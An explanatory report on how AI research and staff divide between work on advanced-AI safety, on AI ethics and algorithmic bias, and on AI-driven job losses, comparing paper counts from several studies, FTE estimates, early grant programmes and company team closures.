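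## What share of published research concerns advanced AI, and what share concerns bias?

In 2025, 6.4% of the papers accepted at ten leading AI conferences were about AI safety and 6.0% were about AI ethics. Roughly 2.4% were about algorithmic bias, which is one part of ethics. Five years earlier, there were more than nine ethics papers for every safety paper. Paper counts are the best available evidence of how work divides between safety and bias, since most headcounts of the safety field exclude work on bias by definition. But the shares depend on what counts as safety, and very few of the safety papers deal directly with a catastrophe.

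### How a language model sorted 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro collected the main-track papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 69,290 with a usable abstract. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three cover the ethics and social effects of AI (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). The ethics conferences published only 2.5% of the papers.

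At two minutes per abstract, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to read them all, so Silva and Oduro used language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A keyword search would have been simpler, but "alignment" can mean lining up two images, and "bias" is also a term in statistics. The model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

- AI ethics, meaning research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions.
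- AI safety, meaning research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe.
- Reliability and explainability, meaning research on whether narrower or already deployed models work dependably and how to explain their output.
- General machine learning, for everything else.

Silva and Oduro told the model to choose ethics or safety whenever it was unsure, because they could remove a wrongly included paper later but would never see a wrongly excluded one. This left 8,374 papers. A newer version of the model reread them with a much longer prompt and rated how central ethics or safety was to each paper, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped every paper rated 1, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. Safety therefore made up 34% of the two combined over the six years.

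The rules for borderline cases affect the totals. Methods for training a model without exposing personal data count as ethics, but attacks that extract data from a large language model count as safety, although both concern privacy. Work on altered images that fool a simple image classifier counts as reliability, while similar attacks on a chatbot count as safety. Interpretability counts as safety when it gives general insight into how models work, even if the researchers studied only a toy model.

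### From a tenth to a half

Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, slightly faster than the conferences grew, and stayed at about 5 to 7% of the total. The fairness rows in the table are estimates based on Silva and Oduro's finding that fairness stayed near 40% of ethics research.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
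|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (5%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Fairness papers, within ethics | About 130 | About 485 |
| Safety's share of safety and ethics | 10% | 51% |
| Safety's share of safety and fairness | About 21% | About 73% |

The model counted only 69 more safety papers than ethics papers in 2025, so safety may not have overtaken ethics that year. If the model had wrongly classified 35 ethics papers as safety, ethics would still have been ahead. Safety's rise from a tenth to about a half is much more certain, since no plausible rate of misclassification could produce a 38-fold increase in safety papers.

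Safety's lead over ethics is also clearer at the seven mainstream conferences, which published 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers in 2025. The three ethics conferences, including FAccT, published 27 safety papers and 377 ethics papers.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, gives very similar figures for three of the same conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Safety papers made up 0.7% of those accepted in 2020, 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. The 2026 share, which does not yet include NeurIPS, was 8.3%. These figures are only a partial check on Silva and Oduro's, because both classifications used DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes, but they suggest that growth continued after 2025.

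### How much of ethics research is about bias

Fairness and discrimination make up the largest part of the ethics class, with 1,778 papers, or 42%. About half of these papers concern how algorithms distribute things such as loans, jobs and medical care. Another 690 cover stereotypes and social bias, for example in text that a language model writes. The remaining 205 cover systems that work less well for some groups, such as speech recognition that makes more mistakes with certain accents.

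Privacy comes next, with 976 papers. The remaining papers in the class cover topics including copyright, misinformation, regulation and moral philosophy, and 58 of them concern labour and data work. Some papers outside the fairness group also concern bias, including many of the 67 on auditing algorithms and the 18 on discrimination and rights law. Adding all 85 would raise the share only from 42% to 44%.

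Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy, while those at FAccT and AIES are spread across governance, participation and accountability. Many ethics papers at machine-learning conferences are therefore technical papers on protecting data and don't address discrimination.

Safety research has moved further ahead of bias research than a comparison with all ethics papers suggests. In 2020 there were nearly four fairness papers for each safety paper, but by 2025 safety papers outnumbered fairness papers by more than 2.5 to one. Safety probably passed fairness in 2024, since 40% of that year's ethics papers would have been about 400 at most.

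Research on racial bias is a much smaller category. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers that focused on race, more than half of them at the three ethics conferences. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, six of them only when describing a dataset. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of this gap comes from their own rules, which usually put social bias in language models under ethics. They therefore also recorded the words each abstract used for racial harm, however they had classified the paper, and found that only three of the 254 papers used the language of safety. Yet several of the others studied safety measures, and found that filters for toxic language or training meant to align a model could harm speakers of African American English.

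### Is the safety class about catastrophe?

Three topics make up 72% of the papers in the safety class. Interpretability accounts for 761 papers, red-teaming for 422, and alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as people want, for 398. The definition of the class mentions loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, but only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are on the topics closest to catastrophe. Fourteen of those are on scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on control and one on biological risk.

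Silva and Oduro probably go too far when they conclude from the 28 papers that peer-reviewed safety research barely deals with catastrophic risk. They counted each paper under one main topic, so a paper that uses interpretability to catch a deceptive model might appear only under interpretability. The class also has 113 papers on scalable oversight, which studies how people could supervise AI that is better than they are at the task. Many researchers in that area are trying to prevent a loss of control.

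Many other papers could be classed as safety research without being intended to address catastrophic risk. A researcher who works out how a small network adds two numbers may simply be curious, and one who studies jailbreaks may want to stop a shop's chatbot from insulting customers. The model found no mention of any kind of harm in 37% of the safety abstracts. Removing those papers would leave about 1,400. The number that openly address catastrophic risk is therefore between 28 and about 1,400, a range too wide to be much use.

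Silva and Oduro report that only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. This comparison is easy to misread because they told the model not to count general references to "harmful content" or abstracts that mentioned only catastrophic risk. A paper about preventing human extinction could therefore be counted as not mentioning harm to people.

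A direct measure would score each paper's relevance to existential risk. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* rejects this approach because language models did the task badly and even people's judgements could contradict one another. It instead sorts papers by topic, and places 101 of its 2,328 safety papers under scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk. That is about 4%, three times Silva and Oduro's share. The inclusion of 2026 may explain some of the difference, and the two models may also have classified papers differently.

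In 2020 more than half of the safety papers were about understanding models. By 2025 about a third were, and 60% were about attacking models, defending them or restricting what they do. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals, fell from 18% of safety papers to less than 1% because the total became nearly 40 times larger. The percentages imply that the number of agent foundations papers stayed about the same, with about six in 2020 and eight in 2025.

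### Preprints, forum posts and journals

Silva and Oduro left out preprints, journals, workshop papers and industry reports. They also left out the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers would naturally publish a new test of dangerous capabilities. This could be one reason they found only 11 papers on that subject.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that the newest safety research often circulates as preprints and blog posts. Their collection, which includes papers from laboratories' websites, has 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers. These nearly equal counts aren't evidence that research divides equally, because the two researchers assembled each half separately and by a different method.

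*How much of ML research is about AI safety* also warns that counting conference papers misses a large part of safety work. It describes its results as evidence of how safety is entering machine learning, rather than as a measure of the whole safety field. Research on catastrophic risk is probably undercounted the most, because several organisations that specialise in it publish reports on their own websites.

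Conference counts also miss some ethics research. A legal scholar who writes about discriminatory lending is likely to publish in a law review, and a sociologist who studies predictive policing may write a book. Nobody seems to have measured whether the counts miss more safety research or more ethics research, so safety's true share could be higher or lower than its share of conference papers.

Including preprints and posts would create other problems. Many papers appear online before they are published at a conference, so a careless count would include them twice. Peer review also provides a minimum standard, without which a forum post written in an afternoon would count as much as a paper reporting a year of experiments.

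### How reliable are the labels?

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a different model, Google's Gemma, repeat the classification on samples of several hundred papers. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time. They had more trouble deciding whether safety or ethics was central to it. They agreed on 85% of papers, but since most papers passed this test, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is the part of the remaining gap that they closed:

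κ = (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The result of 0.46 is moderate, and Silva and Oduro call this label their weakest. Kappa can understate agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, and a measure designed for such cases gave 0.79.

One of the authors then settled the disagreements by reading the titles and abstracts. The author agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 disputes about whether the concern was central, but in only 12 of 30 about whether to keep a paper at all. In the other 18, the model had kept papers that the author would have dropped, such as papers on bias in the purely statistical sense. These mistakes were to be expected because the model had been told to keep doubtful papers, and the second reading should have removed many of them.

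The person who judged the labels in these checks had helped write the definitions, and nobody else repeated the judgements. The checks also could not detect a paper that both models mislabelled in the same way. The labels are good enough to show a large change over several years, but not to show whether a difference of 69 papers is real.

Silva and Oduro are also critics of AI safety. They start from the work of Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist who argued that Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as representative of all humanity. They argue that AI cannot be safe while anti-Black racism goes unaddressed, and they accept the argument that much of the safety movement's thinking comes from eugenics. They used Wynter's work to derive three expectations about how safety research would treat racial harm, stated what results would contradict each one, and found that all three held.

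Their views give them a reason to find that safety research is large, powerful and uninterested in race. But they defined safety narrowly, which reduced the number of papers they counted as safety research, and the LessWrong post, which had no such argument to support, found almost the same growth. Their views matter more to what they infer from the figures. In particular, a count of abstracts cannot establish their claim that the field overlooks harms to Black people because of its intellectual origins.

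### A wider definition doubles safety's share

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that safety and ethics research were almost the same size. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether each paper's main topic was safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers.

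They classified these papers as purely safety, purely ethics or mixed, based on their keywords. Of the papers, 44.6% contained only safety keywords, 45.9% contained only ethics keywords, and 9.5% contained both.

The labels therefore depend on vocabulary, and some of the keywords are very general. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "honesty", and the ethics list includes "copyright" and "transparency". A paper about testing a hiring system for gender bias could count as mixed just because its abstract contains the word "testing".

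The keyword search also missed more ethics papers than safety papers. In a trial on papers that Roytburg and Miller had already labelled, it found 91% of the safety papers but only 80% of the ethics papers. If it missed papers at the same rates in the full collection, the corrected ethics share would be about 54% of the unmixed papers. But the collection has no papers from NeurIPS or ICML in 2025, the year with the most safety research, so it probably understates safety's share for the whole period.

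Roytburg and Miller's results differ from Silva and Oduro's mainly because the two studies define safety differently. Roytburg and Miller defined it as the technical work of making advanced AI robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. In practice, this covered uncertainty, verification and explainability, even for models that could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. Making an image classifier work in fog could count as safety research under this definition, but Silva and Oduro would call it reliability.

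Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers across the two collections. Roytburg and Miller had labeled 52% of these as safety or explainability and the rest as ethics. Silva and Oduro's model gave the same label to 81% of the ethics papers but only 27% of the safety papers. It classed most of the other safety papers as reliability or general machine learning. For example, papers on "conservative" reinforcement learning use safety terms for methods that avoid untested actions, often just to get better results. Under the model's narrower labels, about 680 of the matched papers concern safety and 1,940 concern ethics, so safety's share of the two is 26%, half its share under Roytburg and Miller's wider definition.

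The narrower definition is better for comparing research on advanced-AI risk with research on bias, because most work on reliability has little to do with either. But it still includes all the general interpretability papers.

### Counts that put safety and bias together

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, has a much larger count. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Newer data on its *AI safety* page list 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024. That is 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles.

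Many of these articles are about bias. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do what they are meant to do "with minimal adverse side effects". ETO assumes that the designers of a credit-scoring system don't intend it to discriminate illegally by race, so it treats such discrimination as a side effect and research on preventing it as safety research. The definition also covers robustness and explainability, but leaves out most work on privacy, public policy and the meaning of fairness. It would include a method for making loan decisions satisfy a particular definition of fairness, but not an article arguing that the definition was unjust.

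ETO's 2% is lower than the conference figures mainly because it is a share of AI research of every kind. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 about AI in medicine alone. The 2% indicates how much AI research tries to make systems dependable and harmless, but not how that research divides between catastrophic risk and bias.

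Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) uses another combined category, "responsible AI". Leading conferences accepted 992 such papers in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 29%, according to HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The chapter on responsible AI in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety. Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers more than tripled in the same year that the responsible AI total rose by 29%, so steady growth in a combined total can hide large changes in the research within it.

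### Why a share of papers is not a share of people

Roytburg and Miller also classified 20,690 authors by the papers they had written. Leaving out mixed papers and authors, safety accounted for 49% of the papers but 57% of the authors. The shares in the table leave out the same groups. In the table, "narrow" means Silva and Oduro's definition of safety and "wide" means Roytburg and Miller's.

| Definition | What is counted | Safety | Ethics | Safety's share |
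|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Papers at ten conferences | 2,182 | 4,226 | 34% |
| Wide | Papers at 12 conferences | 2,874 | 2,959 | 49% |
| Narrow | Papers in both collections | About 680 | About 1,940 | 26% |
| Wide | Papers in both collections | 2,226 | 2,091 | 52% |
| Wide | Authors at 12 conferences | 9,634 | 7,264 | 57% |

Safety's share of authors is higher partly because a purely safety paper adds more new authors to the count, on average, than a purely ethics paper. A paper from a large engineering team can add 20 authors to the safety total, while a philosopher writing alone adds one to the ethics total.

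Among the 4,564 people with at least two papers, 27% were purely safety, 22% purely ethics and 51% mixed. Mixed authors do not necessarily divide their work equally, since someone with 19 safety papers and one ethics paper counts as mixed. People who publish more are therefore more likely to be mixed. If authors picked two papers at random from the collection, 59% would be mixed, so the 51% figure is not evidence of unusually close contact between the fields. Roytburg and Miller's own analysis of co-authorship points to strong separation.

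Most authors had only one paper in the collection, including 8,401 of the 9,634 purely safety authors. This helps explain why there are so many more authors than the 1,100 full-time equivalents McAleese estimates for the whole field. If each of those 8,401 people spent three months on their paper, their work would total about 2,100 years, equivalent to 350 full-time researchers over six years. Many of the papers would also not count as safety under a narrower definition.

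The headcounts and the papers also cover different people. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* checked safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found links for five of the nine papers in 2019, but for only 150 of 954 in 2026. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the links, but most recent safety papers still seem to come from people with no visible connection to the organised field. McAleese's list of organisations would miss nearly all of these people. Some are full-time safety researchers at universities, and others probably wrote one paper on jailbreaks but mainly work on other topics.

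Company staff are heavily underrepresented in conference papers. Anthropic's researchers appear on 51 of the 2,328 safety papers in the post, or about 2%, although the company had about 7% of the technical workforce in McAleese's 2025 list, and Olson's count of its safety staff is higher. Many of these staff test models before release or publish on the company's website. Counting them would raise safety's share of people above its share of papers, but a fair count would also include the auditors, regulators and campaigners who work on bias and rarely submit papers to NeurIPS.

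## How do organisations and their staff divide between present harms and catastrophic risk?

At least among researchers who publish at the leading conferences, about as many seem to work on present harms as on advanced-AI risk. The split looks very different in lists of AI safety organisations. About 90% of the staff McAleese counted in 2025 work outside the five broadest organisations on his lists, but he was looking for organisations concerned with advanced AI. Few organisations publish how their staff divide, so the evidence comes from grants, paper authors and the history of particular teams.

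### The first 37 grants

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, summarises each project.

The table sorts the projects by the main problem described in those summaries. A project counts under advanced-AI risk if it mainly concerned AI that equals or surpasses people, or how people could keep control of such AI. It counts under jobs if it mainly concerned work and income. The table divides the rest by subject and puts four doubtful cases in a separate row.

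| Main problem | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced-AI risk | 13 | Seth Baum: the steps by which people might build superintelligent AI |
| Human values or safety training, with no particular level of AI in mind | 4 | Owain Evans: learning what people want from their often irrational choices |
| Reliability and security | 12 | Thomas Dietterich: AI that acts cautiously in situations its designers did not foresee |
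| Ethics, law and weapons | 6 | Peter Asaro: who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm |
| Jobs | 2 | Michael Webb: tax policy during a move to a fully automated economy |

By this rule, 13 to 17 of the 37 projects (35% to 46%) were about advanced AI. None was mainly about algorithmic discrimination. Michael Wooldridge's project, a code of ethics for AI research, came fairly close, but it dealt with medicine, self-driving vehicles and automated trading in general.

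The doubtful cases probably belong with advanced AI. Three of the four project leaders, Evans, Vincent Conitzer and Jacob Steinhardt, have groups on McAleese's 2025 list of technical safety organisations, with 20 FTEs in total. A reader could not have told from the 2015 project summaries that Conitzer and Steinhardt would later lead safety research groups. Conitzer wanted to build a system that could make plausible moral judgements, and Steinhardt planned a summer programme for gifted school students.

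The share could be much higher under the funder's own criteria. The call for proposals, quoted in Communications of the ACM, gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if it became far more capable. Applicants could work on advanced AI directly, or on near-term problems if solving them was likely to be a first step towards long-term solutions. If the 12 reliability and security projects all qualified in the second way, 29 of the 37 projects (78%) were about advanced-AI risk in the funder's sense. Dietterich's project fits well, because an AI system that turns to people for help when it is unsure would be useful at any level of ability. The case is weaker for Michael Wellman's study of how trading software could destabilise financial markets.

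The call may also explain why there was nothing on bias. A researcher who wanted to test sentencing software for racial bias had little reason to apply for money meant for problems with far more capable AI. The summaries cover only successful applicants, so they do not show whether any such proposal was rejected.

Advanced AI received a larger share of the money than of the projects. Nick Bostrom was to receive $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on long-term AI policy, while Moshe Vardi was to receive $69,000 for a one-day meeting on AI and work. These two grants and three others for workshops and education came to about $1.95 million. The Future of Life Institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives a total of $6.5 million for all 37 projects, so the other 32 received an average of about $140,000 each. If the advanced-AI projects among those 32 received that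 average, the 13 advanced-AI projects in the table's first row received nearly half of the money.

### Five broad organisations on a narrow list

McAleese's 2025 non-technical list has 489 FTEs, of which 110 are at organisations that work wholly or largely on broader questions. The European AI Office, which helps to enforce the European Union's AI law, has 50. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence has 25, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has five. The Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York, which both study how AI affects society, have 15 each.

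The Leverhulme researcher guessed that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to very advanced AI, and expected a similar share at some of the other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. This is weak evidence for the other four organisations, so the table applies the quarter to them only to show how much difference that share would make. The last column adds the 620 FTEs on the technical list.

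| How the five organisations count | Their FTEs | Non-technical total | Overall total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 110 | 489 | 1,109 |
| AI Office in full, the others by a quarter | 65 | 444 | 1,064 |
| All by a quarter | 27.5 | 406.5 | 1,026.5 |
| Not at all | 0 | 379 | 999 |

Leaving out the five organisations would cut the non-technical total by 22%, but the overall total by only 10%. The choice therefore matters a good deal when estimating how many people work on AI policy for catastrophic risk, but has little effect on the rough size of the whole field. Nearly half of the reduction would come from the AI Office, whose legal duties cover both discrimination and large-scale risks from the most capable models.

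Cutting every figure to a quarter would probably be too severe, because McAleese said he had already guessed what fraction of each organisation's staff focused on AI safety. His five FTEs for the Stanford institute, for example, can only be a small part of its staff. Taking a quarter of that number would exclude the rest of the staff twice. His concession about Leverhulme doesn't show that he made the same mistake everywhere.

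He may also have undercounted staff at organisations closer to the centre of the field. He gave the Future of Life Institute 10 FTEs, but the institute says it has more than 35 full-time staff. If all of them worked on advanced AI, the 25 he left out would offset nearly a third of the FTEs lost by counting only a quarter of those at the five broad organisations. But the institute's work isn't purely about catastrophe either. Florida's governor has directed state agencies to work with it on protecting families from harm by AI, which sounds much more like work on present harms.

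The 110 FTEs do not measure the size of the present-harms community, because that community was outside McAleese's subject and he had no reason to search for its organisations. He included AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, but not the Partnership on AI, Data & Society (the New York institute where Oduro works) or the Distributed AI Research Institute (which Timnit Gebru founded to study the harms of AI).

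### How many people work on present harms?

The two main AI ethics conferences accepted 444 papers in 2025, up from 138 in 2020, an increase of 26% a year. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) accepted 206 of the 2025 papers, and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) accepted 238, according to Silva and Oduro.

The lowest figure for the number of people working on bias comes from conference attendance. The ACM, the computing society that runs FAccT, said in its press release *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025) that it expected more than 500 people at that year's conference, including policymakers and civil society leaders as well as researchers. The figure is a forecast, and it leaves out many people who work on bias but could not afford to travel to Athens or had no reason to go.

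The number of authors must be larger, since most papers have several. Roytburg and Miller's collection has about 2.5 authors for each purely ethics paper, or 3.1 with mixed papers and authors added. At those ratios, the 444 papers at FAccT and AIES in 2025 would have about 1,100 to 1,400 authors. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the collection covers six years, and people who write several papers lower the ratio more over six years than in one.

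Many more people try to publish there. FAccT (2026) reports a record 985 full submissions for that year's conference, up from 812. At the same ratios, between 2,400 and 3,100 people wrote them. Some were students on their first project, and others probably worked mainly in law or sociology and wrote about AI once.

A stricter count includes only authors with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection, of whom 1,003 wrote only on ethics. That is a reasonable estimate of the number of core ethics specialists, but the collection covers 2020 to 2025, so some of them have left the field. The count also excludes anyone who wrote many papers on fairness if one of them contains a safety keyword.

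None of these numbers is in FTEs, the unit McAleese used. For a rough conversion, suppose an average paper takes its authors a combined six months to a year of full-time work. The 1,213 ethics papers that Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences in 2025 would then represent about 600 to 1,200 FTEs, and the 1,282 safety papers about 640 to 1,280. Roughly 40% of the ethics papers concerned fairness, which gives 240 to 490 FTEs for algorithmic bias.

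| What is counted | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attendance at FAccT | More than 500 people | 2025 |
| Authors of papers at FAccT and AIES | About 1,100–1,400 people | 2025 |
| Authors of submissions to FAccT | About 2,400–3,100 people | 2026 |
| Authors with two or more papers, all on ethics | 1,003 people | 2020–2025 |
| Research time behind ethics papers at ten conferences | About 600–1,200 FTEs | 2025 |
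| Research time behind fairness papers at the same conferences | About 240–490 FTEs | 2025 |

The conversion assumes that safety and ethics papers take the same amount of work, which nobody has checked. A study based on 40 interviews with welfare claimants could easily take more work than a paper on a new jailbreak. If ethics papers took twice as much work as safety papers on average, ethics would have nearly twice as many FTEs as safety.

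All these figures leave out people who do not write conference papers, such as regulators who investigate biased credit scores, lawyers who sue over them, and campaigners against facial recognition. Companies also employ people under titles such as "responsible AI lead" or "AI governance manager", and no reliable headcount of these jobs has turned up. Even a good count would be hard to divide, because an AI governance manager at a bank might check loan decisions for discrimination, approve new software and write the rules on customer data in the same week.

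The 600 to 1,200 FTEs in ethics can't be compared directly with McAleese's 1,100, because nearly half of his total is policy and advocacy staff, while the ethics figure covers only research time. Adding the regulators, lawyers and company staff who deal with present harms would probably make the ethics community the larger of the two, perhaps by a wide margin.

### Do the same people work on both?

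Some researchers publish on both subjects, but most seem to collaborate within their own community. In Roytburg and Miller's network of authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations linked people from the same community. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

Part of this separation comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, and co-authors share all the keywords of a joint paper. They will therefore tend to have the same label even if neither cares which community the other belongs to. The comparison with chance does not correct for this, because it shuffles the labels among authors without regard to who wrote what.

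Another of their measures shows a smaller gap. A chain of no more than five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random. The two groups are therefore less connected than they would be by chance, but they are not isolated from each other.

The links also depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two communities. In a network with shuffled labels the figure was 53%, so most of this concentration is normal for research networks, where a few people have many co-authors.

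Some organisations try to bring the two groups together. Roytburg and Miller praise the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which McAleese counted as having three FTEs, for combining both groups' concerns in its mission. They add that its call for papers still puts the topics in separate tracks.

### What people in each community study

Staff at safety organisations do not necessarily work on catastrophic risk every day. No survey seems to have asked AI researchers which risks they work on, so the nearest substitute is to classify their papers by risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed about 60 specific risks for ethics and a similar number for safety. One of them then read the titles and abstracts of all 3,550 papers in their collection and assigned each paper up to three risks.

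The ethics papers, all from FAccT and AIES, deal most often with discrimination, toxic content and exclusion. Within that group, the most common subject is bias in automated decisions, followed by the lack of good ways to measure fairness. Many other papers are about unclear liability, explanations that people cannot use, or the mass collection of personal data. Someone who attends FAccT is therefore quite likely to work on bias, but may well work on something else.

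The safety papers came from laboratories including Anthropic, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the UK's AI Security Institute, yet the most common type of risk they covered was poor design or testing. Examples are a badly chosen model, a misleading benchmark, or overfitting, in which a system learns the quirks of its training data and then fails on new data. A smaller group of papers covered weapons development, cyberattacks and political destabilisation.

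This result suggests that McAleese's 1,100 FTEs are a better measure of how many people work at organisations with a certain purpose than of how many study catastrophic risks directly. It does not prove that safety staff have lost interest in catastrophe. A researcher who fears losing control of advanced AI might spend a year improving benchmarks, because a bad test cannot show whether a system is dangerous. The laboratories also include Google Research and Meta, where many people have no such motive. And a single reader assigned all the categories, so another reader might have sorted many papers differently.

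The subjects overlap more than they used to. Since 2024 the ethics papers have begun to cover jailbreaks and cyberattacks, which were once mostly safety topics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of the two collections year by year and found that the safety papers were becoming more like the ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose sound alike, could account for some of this.

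### Teams that companies opened and closed

Companies have closed teams working on present harms and teams working on catastrophic risk. Before the recent closures, Google lost Gebru, one of its best-known ethics researchers. Silva and Oduro write that the company fired her over a paper on the risks of large language models, though Google maintained that she had resigned. She then founded her own institute, so she stayed in the field, but a count of company staff would no longer include her.

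Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023. The team had helped product designers apply the company's principles. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules. Later that year Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative AI. Some of them may have continued to check models for bias in their new jobs, but outsiders can't tell.

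OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on catastrophic risk. The company set it up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work, and other members joined different teams at OpenAI. In October 2024 the company also closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how well prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for very capable AI.

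These closures are weak evidence of changes in headcount, because people often carried on with the same work elsewhere. If Mentat's breakdown of Olson's count is right, OpenAI had about 200 safety staff by 2026, far more than McAleese had found there in any year. McAleese's 2025 list includes a new Meta group for the alignment and safety of superintelligence, which he put at five FTEs. No similar count exists for staff who work on bias at these companies. Olson's total includes an unspecified number of people who deal with present harms.

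The companies' published safety frameworks suggest where new staff are likely to go. A company that commits to testing each model for help with biological weapons more or less has to employ people who can run those tests. Most of the frameworks contain no such commitment about discrimination. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework requires an independent AI ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's covers discriminatory results from ordinary use. A company can employ people to test for bias without promising it in a safety framework, and anti-discrimination law gives it a reason to. But those people may work in the legal department or on a product team, where a count of "AI safety staff" is unlikely to include them.

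## How many people study job losses from AI, and do they belong to the field?

Perhaps 500 people a year write economics papers on AI and work, which may amount to 125 to 500 full-time workers. Most are economists, so counts of people working on AI safety or AI ethics seldom include them. Whether they belong in those counts depends largely on whether mass unemployment would be an ordinary economic problem or could lead to a lasting loss of people's control over their societies.

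### Fifty-eight conference papers

In Silva and Oduro's collection, "labor and data work" is the main subject of 58 of the 4,226 ethics papers, or 1.4%. This probably overstates the share on job losses, because the category also includes data work, which usually means labelling images or rating a chatbot's answers so that a company can use the results to train AI. A study of low pay for this work would fit the category without mentioning unemployment. Silva and Oduro refer readers to an appendix for the definition, but the appendix doesn't contain one. They group the category with community-centred design under "Participation & Power", which suggests they had working conditions in mind at least as much as automation.

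A few papers on job losses may instead be among the 33 on "environmental and societal impact". If every paper in both categories were about job losses, the share would be only 2.2%. None of the 19 safety topics is about employment.

"Labour" is a poor search term in computing research for the same reason. *Digital Labor* (2025), a review of papers published between 2015 and 2024, combines work on automation with work on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short online tasks for small payments. It found 34 papers from 2015 to 2017 and 42 from 2018 to 2020, but these totals don't show how many were about job losses.

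AI conferences are the wrong place to look for research on job losses, because economists usually circulate a working paper and then publish in a journal. Silva and Oduro's collection doesn't include working papers or journal articles.

### What economists publish

RePEc, an index of economics research, sends out a list of new working papers on AI about once a week. The issues in its archive, *Report NEP-AIN*, listed 515 papers in 2024 and 617 in 2025. They listed another 497 in 2026 by 27 July, 43% more than in the same months of 2025.

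Many of these papers have nothing to do with jobs. Of the first five in the 3 November issue of RePEc's *New Economics Papers on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two concern work. One is on how employers plan to use AI in white-collar work, and the other is on whether training with AI makes workers more productive. A third is about the effect of language models on academic writing. If two in five papers concern work, there were about 250 in 2025. Only the paper on employers' plans is close to the subject of unemployment, and if one in five is that close, there were about 120. But five papers are a tiny sample, and even if they were a random one, the true number on work could be anywhere from about 30 to 530.

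The count is much larger if it includes automation in general. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) ran four searches on AI, employment, labour markets and occupations, with "automation" and "robots" among the search terms. They found about 21,000 abstracts published since 2020, or more than 3,000 a year. Part of the difference must come from "automation", which brings in older subjects such as industrial robots in car factories. But they also searched journals in business, sociology and computer science, and the total doesn't show how many papers each term added.

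Equitable Growth's *Navigating the research on the impacts of AI* (2026), a guide to the think tank's database of research on AI and work, uses a narrower definition that excludes robotics and computer vision. A study of warehouse packers losing their jobs to robots could therefore count under the broader definition but not this one.

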